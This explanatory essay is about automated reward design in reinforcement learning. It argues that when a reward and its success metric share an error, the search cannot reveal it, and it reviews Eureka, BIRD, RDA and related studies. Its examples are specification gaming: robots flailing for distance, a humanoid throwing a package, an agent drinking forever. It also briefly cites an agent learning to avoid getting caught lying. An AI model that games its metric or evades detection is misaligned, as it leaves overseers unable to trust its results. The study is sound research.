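# Why automated reward search cannot catch errors shared with its success metric

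## How automated reward search works

Reinforcement learning teaches a computer program a skill by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, which in most of the cases below is a simulated robot with a few objects around it. After each step, a *reward function* returns a number, and training adjusts the agent to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) defines this total as an expected sum of rewards in which later rewards count for somewhat less than earlier ones. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that takes the agent's situation and returns an action. One recorded run of a trained policy is a *rollout*.

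Reward functions are hard to write, so automated reward search uses a program to write them. The program proposes a batch of reward functions, trains a policy on each, and scores the policies on a fixed measure of success. It then keeps the reward function whose policy scored best and tries to improve on it. Since 2023, the proposals have usually come from a large language model, which writes each reward function as a short piece of code.

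### Why the reward is not simply the goal

Suppose a robot hand has to learn to open a door. The obvious reward is 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is not. But an untrained hand moves more or less at random and almost never opens the door, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) measured the effect on ten tasks for a pair of simulated hands, including closing a door, stacking blocks and taking the cap off a bottle. Policies trained only on the success signal succeeded 1.4% of the time on average. With more detailed rewards from six automated searches, the averages ranged from 64% to 92%.

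A detailed reward gives credit for steps toward the goal, a technique designers call shaping. It might give the hand a small reward for moving toward the handle, a larger one for closing the fingers around it, and a still larger one for every degree the door swings.

Designers also add terms to a reward because a robot can accomplish most tasks in several ways, some of them unwelcome. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) gives the example of a humanoid robot rewarded for distance, which may run while flailing its arms or roll along the ground. The paper also describes how practitioners deal with this, which is the procedure that automated searches replace. The designer starts with a simple reward such as distance travelled, trains a policy and watches what it does. The designer then adds a term, for energy spent or for how upright the torso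 is, or changes the weights between the terms, and trains again. This continues until training works and the agent behaves acceptably.

Designing reward functions is slow, and people are not very good at it. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of the reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners polled said they design rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the results are suboptimal.

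### The reward design problem

The task can be put as a formula, which goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto in 2009. Find the reward function R that maximizes

E[ F( A(R) ) ]

Here A is the whole training procedure, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. F takes a policy and returns a score. The formula uses the expected value, E, because training involves chance, so the same reward may yield a good policy on one run and a poor one on the next.

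The formula describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent learns to collect as much R as it can. In the outer loop, the search looks for the R whose policy does best on F. In *R2E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) state that the search uses the performance metric only to choose among rewards, and that the learning agent neither observes it nor optimizes it directly. The search cannot compute F from the reward code alone, so it has to train a policy and run it. On robotics and similar control tasks, one such evaluation takes hours, and Li and colleagues estimate that a complete search takes hundreds of hours.

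The rest of this discussion depends on distinguishing three things that are easy to confuse. A task from Eureka, a system described below, illustrates the difference. A robot arm stands in front of a cabinet, and the task text is "To open the cabinet door".

- The *intended goal*, U, is what the designer wants from the behavior, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here it is an open cabinet, presumably with the handle still attached and without the arm swinging about on the way.
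- The *success metric*, F, is the fixed score by which the search ranks policies. Here it is 1 if the cabinet's position reading exceeds 0.39 and 0 otherwise.
- The *candidate reward*, R, is what the agent trains on. One that Eureka produced for this task adds up a term for how near the gripper is to the handle, a term for how near the two fingers are to it, and a term that grows exponentially as the cabinet opens.

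Two of the three, F and R, appear in the formula. U does not.

Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are standard sets of simulated tasks. A benchmark environment usually comes with a detailed reward that its makers wrote by hand, called the *reference reward*. The language model normally doesn't see this reward, so it has to design one from scratch. However, the search can still use the reference reward to score and rank the policies, in which case the reference reward serves as F.

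### Eureka

Attempts to automate reward search predate language models. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, evolved small reward programs by mutation and selection, which required a large number of evaluations. Faust and colleagues trained up to 1,000 agents to tune the weights of an existing reward, but this method could only adjust terms that someone had supplied.

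Eureka, which Ma and colleagues released in October 2023 and published at a conference in 2024, avoided both limits by having a language model, GPT-4, write the reward code. Most later systems are variations on Eureka.

1. The model receives the task text and the source code of the environment, without any reward code. A script trims the source to the part that defines the measurable state: positions, joint angles, velocities and so on. The model may use only these variables.
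2. The model writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. Each must return its total and also, separately, the value of every component. Some of the programs crash, which is one reason for asking for so many. In every environment tested, at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. Each working candidate trains one policy, always with the same learning algorithm and the same settings.
4. F scores the policies, and the candidate with the highest score wins the round.
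5. The model gets the winning code back, together with a "reward reflection", and writes 16 new candidates on that basis.

The loop runs for five rounds, and the whole search starts from scratch five times to lower the risk of getting stuck in a poor region. A single task can therefore involve training up to 400 policies. The search returns the highest-scoring reward found in any round.

The reward reflection is the model's only information about what happened in training. For each component of the reward, it lists the average value at about ten points during training, along with the maximum, mean and minimum. It lists the same figures for F and for the length of the runs. The numbers are followed by standing advice to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, to rescale, rewrite or drop a component that hardly changes, and to bring a component into range if it is much larger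 than the others. The reflection includes all this because F alone doesn't show why a reward failed. When Ma and colleagues cut the reflection down to the values of F, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

An example from their appendix shows a full turn of the loop. The robot is a humanoid and the text reads "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible". F is the distance gained since the previous step, that is, forward progress and nothing else. In the second round the model produced a reward that comes to this, with the names simplified:

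```
speed   = exp(forward_velocity / 1.0)
posture = exp(torso_height / 1.0)
reward  = speed + posture
```

The policy trained on it reached a score of 3.79. According to the reflection, the speed term had climbed from about 1 to over 200 in the course of training, while the posture term had stayed between 3.0 and 3.3 throughout. The model concluded that posture was having little effect. It softened both terms and added a charge for effort:

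```
speed   = exp(forward_velocity / 5.0)
posture = exp(torso_height / 10.0)
effort  = -exp(size_of_action / 5.0)
reward  = speed + posture + effort
```

The score rose to 4.37. In the first version, the speed term ended up about sixty times as large as the posture term. In the second, at the same speed and height, it would be two to three times as large. F does not measure posture or effort. The model added terms for them without being told to, presumably because people who write rewards for walking robots generally do, and the search kept them because the policy trained with them traveled farther. It is hard to tell how much of the gain they account for, since each candidate gets only one training run at this stage and results vary between runs.

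### What Eureka achieved

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from a general robotics suite, and the other 20 require two dexterous hands. They compared Eureka's rewards with the reference rewards that active researchers had written for these tasks. Eureka's rewards did better on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized gain of 52%.

The 83% is 24 of the 29 tasks, and according to the task-by-task account, the rewards for those 24 were better than the expert reward or on a par with it. On the normalized score, 0 is the result of training directly on F and 1 is the result of training on the expert's reward, so a gain of 52% means an average of 1.52. A few tasks scored far higher, and one reward for the cabinet scored nearly 12. Ma and colleagues capped every task at 3 to keep such cases from dominating the average.

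The comparison gave each side some advantage. The training settings had been tuned to suit the expert rewards, but Eureka could choose its reward from hundreds of trained candidates using the same score that was then used to compare it with the expert rewards. All the results are measurements of F, so for the running humanoid, a better reward means one that produces more forward progress. Ma and colleagues remark that a metric of this kind "may not fully align with human intent", and they ran a small trial in which a person's comments replaced the automatic reflection.

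Eureka's rewards also correlated only weakly with the experts' on most tasks, and on a few the correlation was negative even though Eureka's policy scored higher. On a task where a hand turns an object to a target orientation, one Eureka reward beat the expert's by 45% with a correlation of −0.26. This can happen because the formula defines the goal as a reward that trains a high-scoring policy, and a reward may do that without matching anyone's idea of what to reward at each step.

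### Where the field stands

The systems that followed Eureka mostly changed how the search uses earlier results. Eureka builds each round on the best reward from the previous round and discards the rest, so a bad round can lose a good idea. Chang and colleagues' October 2026 system instead keeps the five best rewards across rounds and gives the language model three jobs: inventing, stabilizing and recombining. It still trains 16 candidates per round and still selects candidates by the performance metric alone. Li and colleagues let a language model agent read the complete record of past attempts and choose what to try next.

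Each new system beats its predecessors in its own paper, but the rankings of those predecessors differ between papers. Chang and colleagues found two of Eureka's successors, RF-Agent and REvolve, clearly ahead of it on six robotics tasks, while Li and colleagues found Eureka ahead of both on ten two-handed tasks. The averages can also mislead. Chang and colleagues' own system averages 2.49 times the expert level and Eureka 1.46 times, but more than half of the 2.49 comes from the cabinet task, on which the expert reward succeeds only 12% of the time. Without that task, the two averages fall to about 1.36 and 1.13.

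BIRD is a benchmark from October 2026, built by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic and described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026). It rewrites 14 published methods as settings of one common program. The researchers compared six of these methods on 21 tasks from four suites: classic simulated locomotion and balance (MuJoCo), a robot arm handling objects (Meta-World), a robot that assists a disabled person (Assistax) and a humanoid (HumanoidBench). The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each search ran five rounds of eight candidates, for a total of 40 trained policies, except for one method that trains only four.

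| Method | What the next round builds on | How it ranks candidates | Policies trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | The winner of the last round | Numerical score | 40 |
| REvolve | Parents drawn from several separate populations | Numerical score | 40 |
| RF-Agent | A branch in a tree of earlier rewards | Numerical score | 40 |
| R* | The last winner, plus parts spliced in from archived rewards | Numerical score | 40 |
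| CARD | Its one current reward | No ranking | 4 |
| RDA | The winner of the last round | Rating of video frames by a model | 40 |

REvolve performed best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. None of the other methods consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty. CARD did worse, but by less than expected given its tenfold smaller budget.

The BIRD team also tested 30 individual design choices by switching them on one at a time, in up to three of the methods and across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped, and all four are simple. They are ranking candidates by task success, giving the model a summary of the feedback, letting it see the last four turns of the exchange, and judging each candidate reward at the point in training when its policy collected the most of that reward, instead of at the end of training. Other changes that sound sensible had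 small or uncertain effects, including supplying the environment's source code, giving tips on reward engineering and keeping a larger population of survivors. The same was true of many of the team's own inventions.

Extra rounds also brought diminishing returns. The team thinks this is probably because nearly all the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mostly adjust the weights. In a separate test, they divided a fixed total of 16 candidates in different ways, from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The division made no difference on seven of ten tasks. On the other three, which were among the hardest, more rounds with feedback helped.

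The search does not seem to be rediscovering the reference reward either. The team measured how far each round's best reward was from the reference, on a scale where 0 means the two favor the same behavior and about 0.7 means they are unrelated. On Meta-World, the four methods tested started at roughly 0.2 to 0.3 and moved slightly further away over five rounds. Closeness to the reference reward barely correlated with the final score.

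The methods differ most in where the ranking comes from. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls a method *supervised* if it uses the benchmark's score during the search and *unsupervised* if it does not. Eureka and most of its successors are supervised. RDA, the only unsupervised method among the six, shows frames from each rollout to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, and has it rate how far the policy completed the task. This model is an automated judge, and its rating replaces the F used in Eureka. RDA's results were less steady on Assistax and HumanoidBench, and the team suspects this is because success there is hard to see in a picture.

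In BIRD's supervised runs, the search ranked policies by the reported benchmark score only on Meta-World, where both were the environment's own success signal. On the other three suites, it ranked policies by the reference reward, and the team then reported a separate measure, such as the humanoid's average forward speed. For the search, F on those suites is the reference reward, because it decides which candidate survives.

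The team assembled two recipes that differ in only one setting. Starting from RDA, they tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and settled on ERA-U, which adds five simple choices to RDA and ranks by the judge's rating. They then switched the ranking to use the reference reward instead and called the result ERA-S. ERA-S placed first and ERA-U second in the pooled ranking over all 21 tasks, and the order stayed the same when the team left out every task they had used in development.

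## The argument that shared errors are invisible to the search

Eureka and its successors find rewards that train policies to score well on F, the success metric, but the designer wants U, the intended goal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* argues that better search helps only as far as its objective captures what people want, and here that objective is F. A stronger claim is that when the reward and F depart from U in the same way, the search cannot reveal the error, however many policies it trains.

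### The premises

The argument runs in four numbered premises.

1. The search ranks candidates by F and by other data, such as training statistics, that do not depend on U.
2. F departs from U on some behavior that the search can reach.
3. So detecting the departure takes information from outside the loop.
4. That information must in the end come from the people whose goal it is.

Premise 3 follows from the first two by a short proof. The proof relies mainly on premise 1, while premise 2 ensures that there is something to detect. Premise 4 is a separate claim about where knowledge of a goal can come from, and a reader can accept the first three premises and still reject it.

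Premise 1 holds for Eureka by construction, since F alone determines the winner of each round and the reward reflection contains only F and training statistics. The designer writes the task text, but does so before the search starts, and the text stays fixed. Some searches break the premise on purpose. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for a car-racing video game in which a vision-language model picks the best driver of each round, and a person then watches that driver and comments on it. The comments give the search information about U, so the argument does not apply to that search as it stands.

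Premise 2 is a claim about particular metrics, and people who build these systems often accept it. Ma and colleagues concede in the Eureka paper that their metric may miss human intent, and that no metric may exist for many open-ended tasks. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues think that designing the metric is not necessarily simpler than designing the reward, since success can be too vague or too complex to quantify. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) ran their experiments on a task whose true metric they could write down. They list this as a limitation, because specifying the metric is often hard and their method would not readily carry over to such cases.

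Even a respected metric for driving can omit much of what matters. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight attributes that a measure of good driving should include. It also examines measures that regulators and companies use, such as miles per collision and miles per fatality. Each covers two of the eight attributes, distance and a count of one kind of bad event. Leaving an attribute out of a measure has the same effect as giving it no weight, so a car that brakes hard enough to make its passengers feel sick scores no worse on either measure.

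Such omissions tend to appear in the reward too, which makes the error shared. One reason is that the reward and the metric use the same measurements. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, point out that designers usually cannot measure an objective like passenger comfort directly, so they substitute something measurable, which an agent may be able to game. In Eureka's cabinet task, the reward and the metric both depend on the door's position. If the simulator doesn't record strain on the handle, neither can account for it.

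### Two worlds with the same record

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *RDA*, describe a simulated humanoid that has to deliver a package, a task in which the designer's wishes matter a good deal. Eureka found a policy that throws the package instead of pushing it, and neither diagnosed nor repaired the problem.

Whether throwing a package is an error depends on what is in it. Suppose that in one world the designer ships sandbags and doesn't mind if the robot throws them, while in another the designer ships glassware. Neither designer thought about throwing, so both wrote the same task text, and both use a metric that returns 1 if the package ends up at its destination. The two worlds also share the same simulator, language model, training algorithm and random seeds, and differ only in U.

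Now run the search in both worlds.

1. The language model receives the same text and the same environment code. With the same seed, it writes the same 16 rewards.
2. The same training algorithm, run on the same rewards with the same seeds, produces the same policies and the same rollouts.
3. F is the same function in both worlds, so it gives these policies the same scores. The same candidate wins, and the reflection on it is the same.
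4. The second round therefore starts from the same prompt as in the other world, and steps 1 to 3 repeat. So does every later round, and both searches return the same reward.

The complete record of the search, D, contains every reward, policy, rollout and score. A test that looks for a mismatch between F and U using only this record is a function of D. Since D is the same in both worlds, the test gives the same result in both. It is therefore wrong in one of them, either raising a false alarm in the world of sandbags or missing the error in the world of glassware.

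Fixing the seeds makes the proof easier to follow, but the result does not depend on it. If the seeds vary, the record varies as well, but any given record is equally probable in the two worlds:

P( D | U₁ ) = P( D | U₂ )

By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses does not change the odds between them. Someone who thought glassware twice as likely as sandbags before reading the record should still think so afterwards.

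The throw is "invisible" only in the sense that the record contains no standard by which it counts as a failure. Anyone who plays the rollout will see the throw itself, and a viewer who knows that the package holds glass supplies that standard.

Designers with different goals would often write different texts and metrics, which is why F carries any information about U. A shipper of glassware who had thought of throwing, for example, would have ruled it out. But designers can't rule out possibilities they haven't thought of, and the proof needs only two designers who want different things and happen to write the same words. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues consider imperfect task text normal, because language is vague and users refine their idea of a good agent by watching agents.

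The proof also applies when the metric is automated. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system in which language models derive the evaluation measures from the task description. This saves people from designing the measures by hand, and it may help with tasks for which they have no good intuition about measuring success. But the description is the same in both worlds, so the measures are too. An automated judge given the same frames and instructions will also return the same ratings.

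A language model may have a good idea of what people usually want done with packages, and that could make one of the two worlds much more probable before the search begins. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the evidence that the search record adds.

A related ambiguity appears in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes considers rewards that depend only on outward behavior and the state of the world. With such a reward, punishing an agent for lying looks the same as punishing it for getting caught lying. As in the two-worlds proof, one set of observations fits two different intentions. Byrnes also expects the agent to learn to avoid getting caught, but this is a prediction about the agent's motives and goes well beyond what the proof establishes.

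### Which errors the search catches

Many errors do show up in the score. Suppose a robot is learning to run and F is the distance it covers. The table shows what happens when the reward, the metric or both depart from the goal. In the top row the designer wants only distance, so F is the right metric. In the other rows the designer wants a fast run that is also steady and upright, and F doesn't measure steadiness or posture.

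| Reward | Metric | Result | The running robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The search catches the error | The reward pays mostly for a high torso. The robot stands tall, goes nowhere, and loses to candidates that run. |
| Right | Wrong | The search rejects a good reward | The reward produces a steady, upright run. A robot that flails its arms gets further, so the steady runner loses. |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | The error is invisible | Reward and metric both pay for distance alone. The robot flails, gets furthest, and wins. |
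| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | The search "corrects" the reward toward the metric | The reward pays too much for posture, so the robot shuffles along stiffly. The search removes the posture term, the robot starts to flail, and the score rises. |

The top row describes a reward-only error. Booth and colleagues recorded an example when they asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to design a reward for a small grid world. The agent has to eat as often as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. One participant reasoned that being hungry but not thirsty was fairly good and gave it a reward of 0.3 per step. The best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. The metric counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry, so this policy scores zero and a search would discard the reward.

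Eureka provides evidence for the second row. In the trial with human comments, Ma and colleagues showed 20 people two videos of a running humanoid. One policy came from the automatic search's best reward, and the other from a reward that a person had shaped by commenting on the robot's gait. A large majority preferred the second, although it ran a bit slower. Since F is forward progress, an automatic search comparing the two would have kept the policy that most viewers liked less.

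The bottom row matters most over a long search, because cases that start there eventually move up one row. The search removes a fault in the reward if it reduces the distance the robot travels, and keeps changes that increase that distance. A term for posture, for example, remains only as long as it helps the robot get further. After enough rounds, the reward and the metric are wrong in the same way. The search therefore removes errors found only in the reward and can create errors shared with the metric, and the score rises in both cases.

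An actual reward can belong in several rows at once. It may score speed correctly, score posture wrongly in a way the metric reveals, and score joint strain wrongly in the same way the metric does.

### How much of a high score is real

A toy model puts numbers on this. Suppose that each candidate's policy has a true value U, and that the metric adds an error E:

F = U + E

U and E are independent across the candidates, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. F therefore has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

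The search trains 16 candidates and keeps the one with the highest F. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so the winner's F is about 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50. To find how much of that is real, multiply the score by the share of the variance that belongs to U:

E[ U | F ] = F × Var(U) / ( Var(U) + Var(E) )

The share is one half, so on average the winner's true value is 1.25 and the other 1.25 is error. The search tends to pick candidates that the metric overrates, even with no built-in preference for them, because choosing the highest F favors a large E as much as a large U.

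If the variances are instead 1.8 for U and 0.2 for E, they still add up to 2, so F has exactly the same distribution as before. The best of 16 still scores about 2.50, but now about 2.25 of that comes from U.

Assuming that U and E are independent is generous, because a metric may overrate precisely the policies that the designer would like least, as when flailing increases distance but ruins the gait. U and E are then negatively correlated. If U has a variance of 1, E has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the variance of F is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, as before, and the winner still scores 2.50. But the share in the formula becomes (1 − 1.5) / 2 = −0.25, so the winner's true value is −0.62, which is lower than the average for a candidate picked at random.

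The table also gives figures for 400 candidates, the number of policies in a full Eureka search. These figures assume independent draws, which is a simplification because later candidates in a real search are revisions of earlier winners.

| Relation of metric to goal | Best F of 16 | Its true value | Best F of 400 | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the variance is error | 2.50 | 1.25 | 4.20 | 2.10 |
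| A tenth of the variance is error | 2.50 | 2.25 | 4.20 | 3.78 |
| Error runs against the goal | 2.50 | −0.62 | 4.20 | −1.05 |

Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which row applies. More candidates give a better estimate of the variance of F, but that variance is 2 in every row, and the scores do not show how it divides between U and E. More rounds raise F further, and each round starts from a winner that was selected partly because of error.

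More random seeds don't help either. Training with the same reward several times and averaging the scores reduces the effect of luck in any single training run, but it doesn't reduce E. E is the amount by which the metric overrates a kind of behavior, and a metric that measures distance overrates a flailing run on every seed.

Extra training does expose some faults that the metric doesn't share. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards for their grid world by how well agents trained on them did on the true metric, then ranked them again after training with a different discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. So a reward that does very well under one discount factor can do badly under another, and retraining will reveal this through a fall in the metric, but a fault that the metric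 shares never causes such a fall.

A second metric can help more than a second batch of seeds. Suppose the designer adds F₂ = U + E₂, where E₂ is independent of both U and E and has the same variance as E. The covariance of the two metrics across candidates then equals the variance of U. The metrics correlate at 0.5 when half of each metric's variance is error and at 0.9 when a tenth is, so the designer can tell these cases apart. Shi and Knox recommend something similar when agents can game a measure, suggesting a set of measures so varied that an agent can game all of them at once only by doing roughly what the designer wanted.

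The method depends on the errors being independent, which the two sets of scores cannot confirm. If neither metric detects flailing, their scores will agree for robots that flail, and the calculation will count this agreement as part of U. The designer has to judge from knowledge of the task whether the metrics share a blind spot. The second metric was itself information from outside the loop, since somebody had to think of it.

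### Where outside information comes from

Researchers have developed several ways to check a reward, and each takes its standard from outside the search. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) compare five of them in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. Three require a ground-truth reward, meaning one already known to be correct, and the other two, including the one they propose, require human preferences. A ground-truth reward is easy to get in a benchmark, where someone wrote it in advance, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) note in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* that it would not be available in real use.

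The measure that Muslimani and colleagues propose compares a person's ranking of a set of behaviors with the reward's ranking of the same set. They illustrate it with a driving task in which a trip that reaches its destination earns a total reward of 10, a car that stays parked earns 0, and a trip that ends in a crash earns −50. These three outcomes are in a sensible order, but the reward also ranks a car that arrives nine times out of ten and crashes the tenth time above the parked car, because its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Most people would leave such a car parked. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, uses the same numbers and marks this ranking as a mismatch with the human one. Asking one person to compare the two cars can expose the fault, whereas no amount of driving data scored with the same reward would.

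Premise 4 is the stronger claim that the information must ultimately come from the people whose goal it is. The case for it starts from the definition of U. If U is what the designer wants, then the designer's wishes determine whether any substitute is right. A safety regulation, a limit on contact force or a panel of strangers can stand in for the designer, but is a good substitute only if it agrees with the designer on the cases that matter.

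This is a claim about where the standard originates, and it allows for many ways of supplying that standard in practice. Knox, Allievi and colleagues accept preferences from one person or from a process that represents many people, such as the making of regulations. In the procedure that Shi and Knox describe, the decision-maker who answers the questions may be a human expert or an algorithm. A critic of premise 4 could go further and argue that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing has already learned the relevant wishes, so nobody needs to ask again. The two-worlds proof doesn't rule this out, and whether it is true of a given automated judge has to be tested by experiment.

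The BIRD researchers take a position between these. They warn that using model judgments to guide further optimization can spread errors that the same models may not detect, and they would not treat a change as an improvement merely because it satisfies an evaluator whose inputs or judgments are flawed. They want people to check systematically whether evaluators can observe the outcomes that matter and whether their judgments follow the intended goal. The evaluators could then assess most policies without a person watching each one.

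Another reason to look at behavior rather than write longer instructions is that the designer sometimes has no settled view until the behavior appears. Knox, Allievi and colleagues criticize designing rewards by trial and error, but they accept it for designing shaping terms, which exist only to help the agent learn, and for cases where watching the agent changes the designer's understanding of what the metric should be. A designer who has never pictured a robot throwing a parcel may have no opinion on it, and more careful questioning beforehand would not have produced one.

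### Limits of the argument

The argument does not prove that F is wrong. Premise 2 has to be established separately for each task, and for some tasks it is false. If the designer of the running robot wants only distance, the flailing robot is a success and the search has worked. The two-worlds proof applies here too, since the record cannot show whether the metric is right or wrong.

The argument also doesn't imply that automated search does worse than designing rewards by hand. People are unreliable at designing rewards. In the grid-world study, 53% of the 30 participants submitted rewards that failed to encode the task, although the task was simple and the experimenters had told them what the metric was. Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined nine published rewards for autonomous driving and found that seven gave a higher total to a trip that crashes halfway than to a car that stays parked.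 They also calculated how many kilometers a car must average between collisions for each reward to rate driving above staying parked. For all nine, that distance was shorter than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, though one of the rewards came from work on a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

Hand design does have one advantage that bears on premise 1, because the designer usually watches the agent between attempts. Knox, Allievi and colleagues suspect this is why they found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. A designer who saw the car going in circles would have changed the reward. The preference for crashing over parking survived the same process, perhaps because finding it takes a calculation. So a person in the loop has information that an automated search lacks, but may still use it poorly.

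Finally, a mismatch does not always do harm. In the toy model, the search whose score is half error still finds a policy well above the average candidate. A metric can also be badly wrong about behavior that no trained policy comes near, which is why premise 2 refers to behavior that the search can reach. And some departures from the goal do little harm. An ugly gait may not matter in a simulation that nobody plans to transfer to a real robot, but the same gait could injure someone if a robot working near people used it.

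## The view that the success metric defines the task

If the designer of the running robot wants only distance, F is the goal and there is no shared error for the search to miss. A defender of automated search can treat every task this way, because whoever sets up a search has to declare what counts as success, and F is that declaration. On this view, if F doesn't account for flailing arms, the designer specified the wrong task and the search still did its job, just as a carpenter does the job by building a table to the wrong measurements a customer gave.

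This view comes from the work that first defined reward search, which showed why a good reward may look quite different from the goal.

### Why the best reward can differ from the goal

In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use the reward to tell an agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. On that advice, the best reward for a task would be the success metric F itself. Barto later helped show that this is often false. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) start from evolution, which selects animals for reproductive success but has also made exploration and play rewarding to them. They therefore separate fitness, by which a designer judges an agent's whole life, from reward, which the agent receives at each step and learns from. They define an optimal reward as one that gives the agent the highest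 average fitness over a collection of environments, weighted by the probability of each.

One of their examples is the hunger-and-thirst world that Booth and colleagues later adapted. An agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves hunger for a single step. Drinking relieves thirst for longer, because thirst returns with a probability of only 0.1 at each step. As in the later version, a thirsty agent cannot eat, and F counts the steps without hunger, so drinking earns no fitness. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigns a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one did best:

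| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The reward is 0.04 lower when the agent is both hungry and thirsty than when it is only hungry, although F does not distinguish between the two states. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst had a similar penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. Some rewards made relieving thirst so attractive that the agent drank plenty but ate too rarely. A person would have trouble guessing the right penalty, but a search can find it by counting meals.

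The reward that copies F is always among the candidates, so the optimal reward can never do worse than that copy. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point this out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010) and attribute the optimal reward's advantage over the copy to the learner's limitations. In their clearest example, a simulated bird searches three dead-end corridors for a worm that it can see only when standing on it. After each meal, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans as if it could see everything relevant, so it expects worms where it found them before and gets stuck. When rewarded only for eating, it ate about one worm in 10,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward function mostly rewarded actions the bird had not tried recently, and with it the bird ate about 409.

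Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that could plan eight steps, the most any plan in these corridors needs, did as well as possible when rewarded only for eating. A bird that could not plan at all moved randomly whatever the reward. Between these extremes, rewarding neglected actions helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. The researchers conjecture that a learner without limits would need no reward other than the designer's own.

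### The case for stipulation

On this account, a reward is a tool for training a particular learner, and nobody can judge it by comparing its code with the goal. The winning reward in the hunger world is twice as high when the agent has eaten and is thirsty as when it has eaten and is not thirsty. A reviewer would take this for a mistake, but it counts as a good reward because agents trained on it spend more of their lives fed.

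The goal then has to be written down somewhere else, and F is the natural place. Booth and colleagues recommend something similar when they advise practitioners to define the reward function twice, once to specify the true problem and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. Li and colleagues make the same division in their 2026 system. They fix the metric, which they call the acceptance metric, and run the scoring outside the language model's working environment, so the model cannot start an evaluation or alter a recorded score.

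Fixing F also has practical advantages. Two teams that share a metric can find out whose search is better, which they couldn't do by appealing to what they really wanted. If an intention is unwritten, a researcher can also bring it up after the fact to dismiss any unwelcome score.

The two-worlds proof does not refute the view, because both shippers ordered a delivery and got one. A defender can grant that the record of the search will never show the shipper of glassware what went wrong, and reply that nobody built the search to advise customers on what to order. This reply does not challenge premises 1 and 3. The remaining dispute is over premise 2, in particular whether the person who wrote F meant it as a complete statement of the goal.

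### Faults that scoring can correct

When nobody doubts F, every fault lies in the reward or the training, and scoring the trained policies can expose it. Booth and colleagues experimented on such a case, keeping the hunger world's rules and metric but cutting each episode to 200 steps. They wanted to know whether designers fit rewards too closely to one learner, as a statistical model can with its training data. They call a reward overfitted if it beats some alternative under the learning conditions the designer tried but loses to that alternative over a wider range of conditions.

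The first experiment used no human designers. The team tested 5,196 rewards, each assigning one of nine values to each of the four states, after removing those that clearly rewarded an agent for drinking forever. They trained ten agents on every reward with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates how good each action is in each situation, then changed one setting and trained again. The rankings of the rewards under different discount factors had correlations of 0.04 and 0.12, in addition to the 0.07 mentioned earlier, and the rankings under two learning rates had a correlation of 0.11. One reward gave −1 in three of the states and 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty. In 1,000 further runs, its average score over a full training run was between about 87,000 and 102,000 with one discount factor, and between about 5,000 and 20,000 with another.

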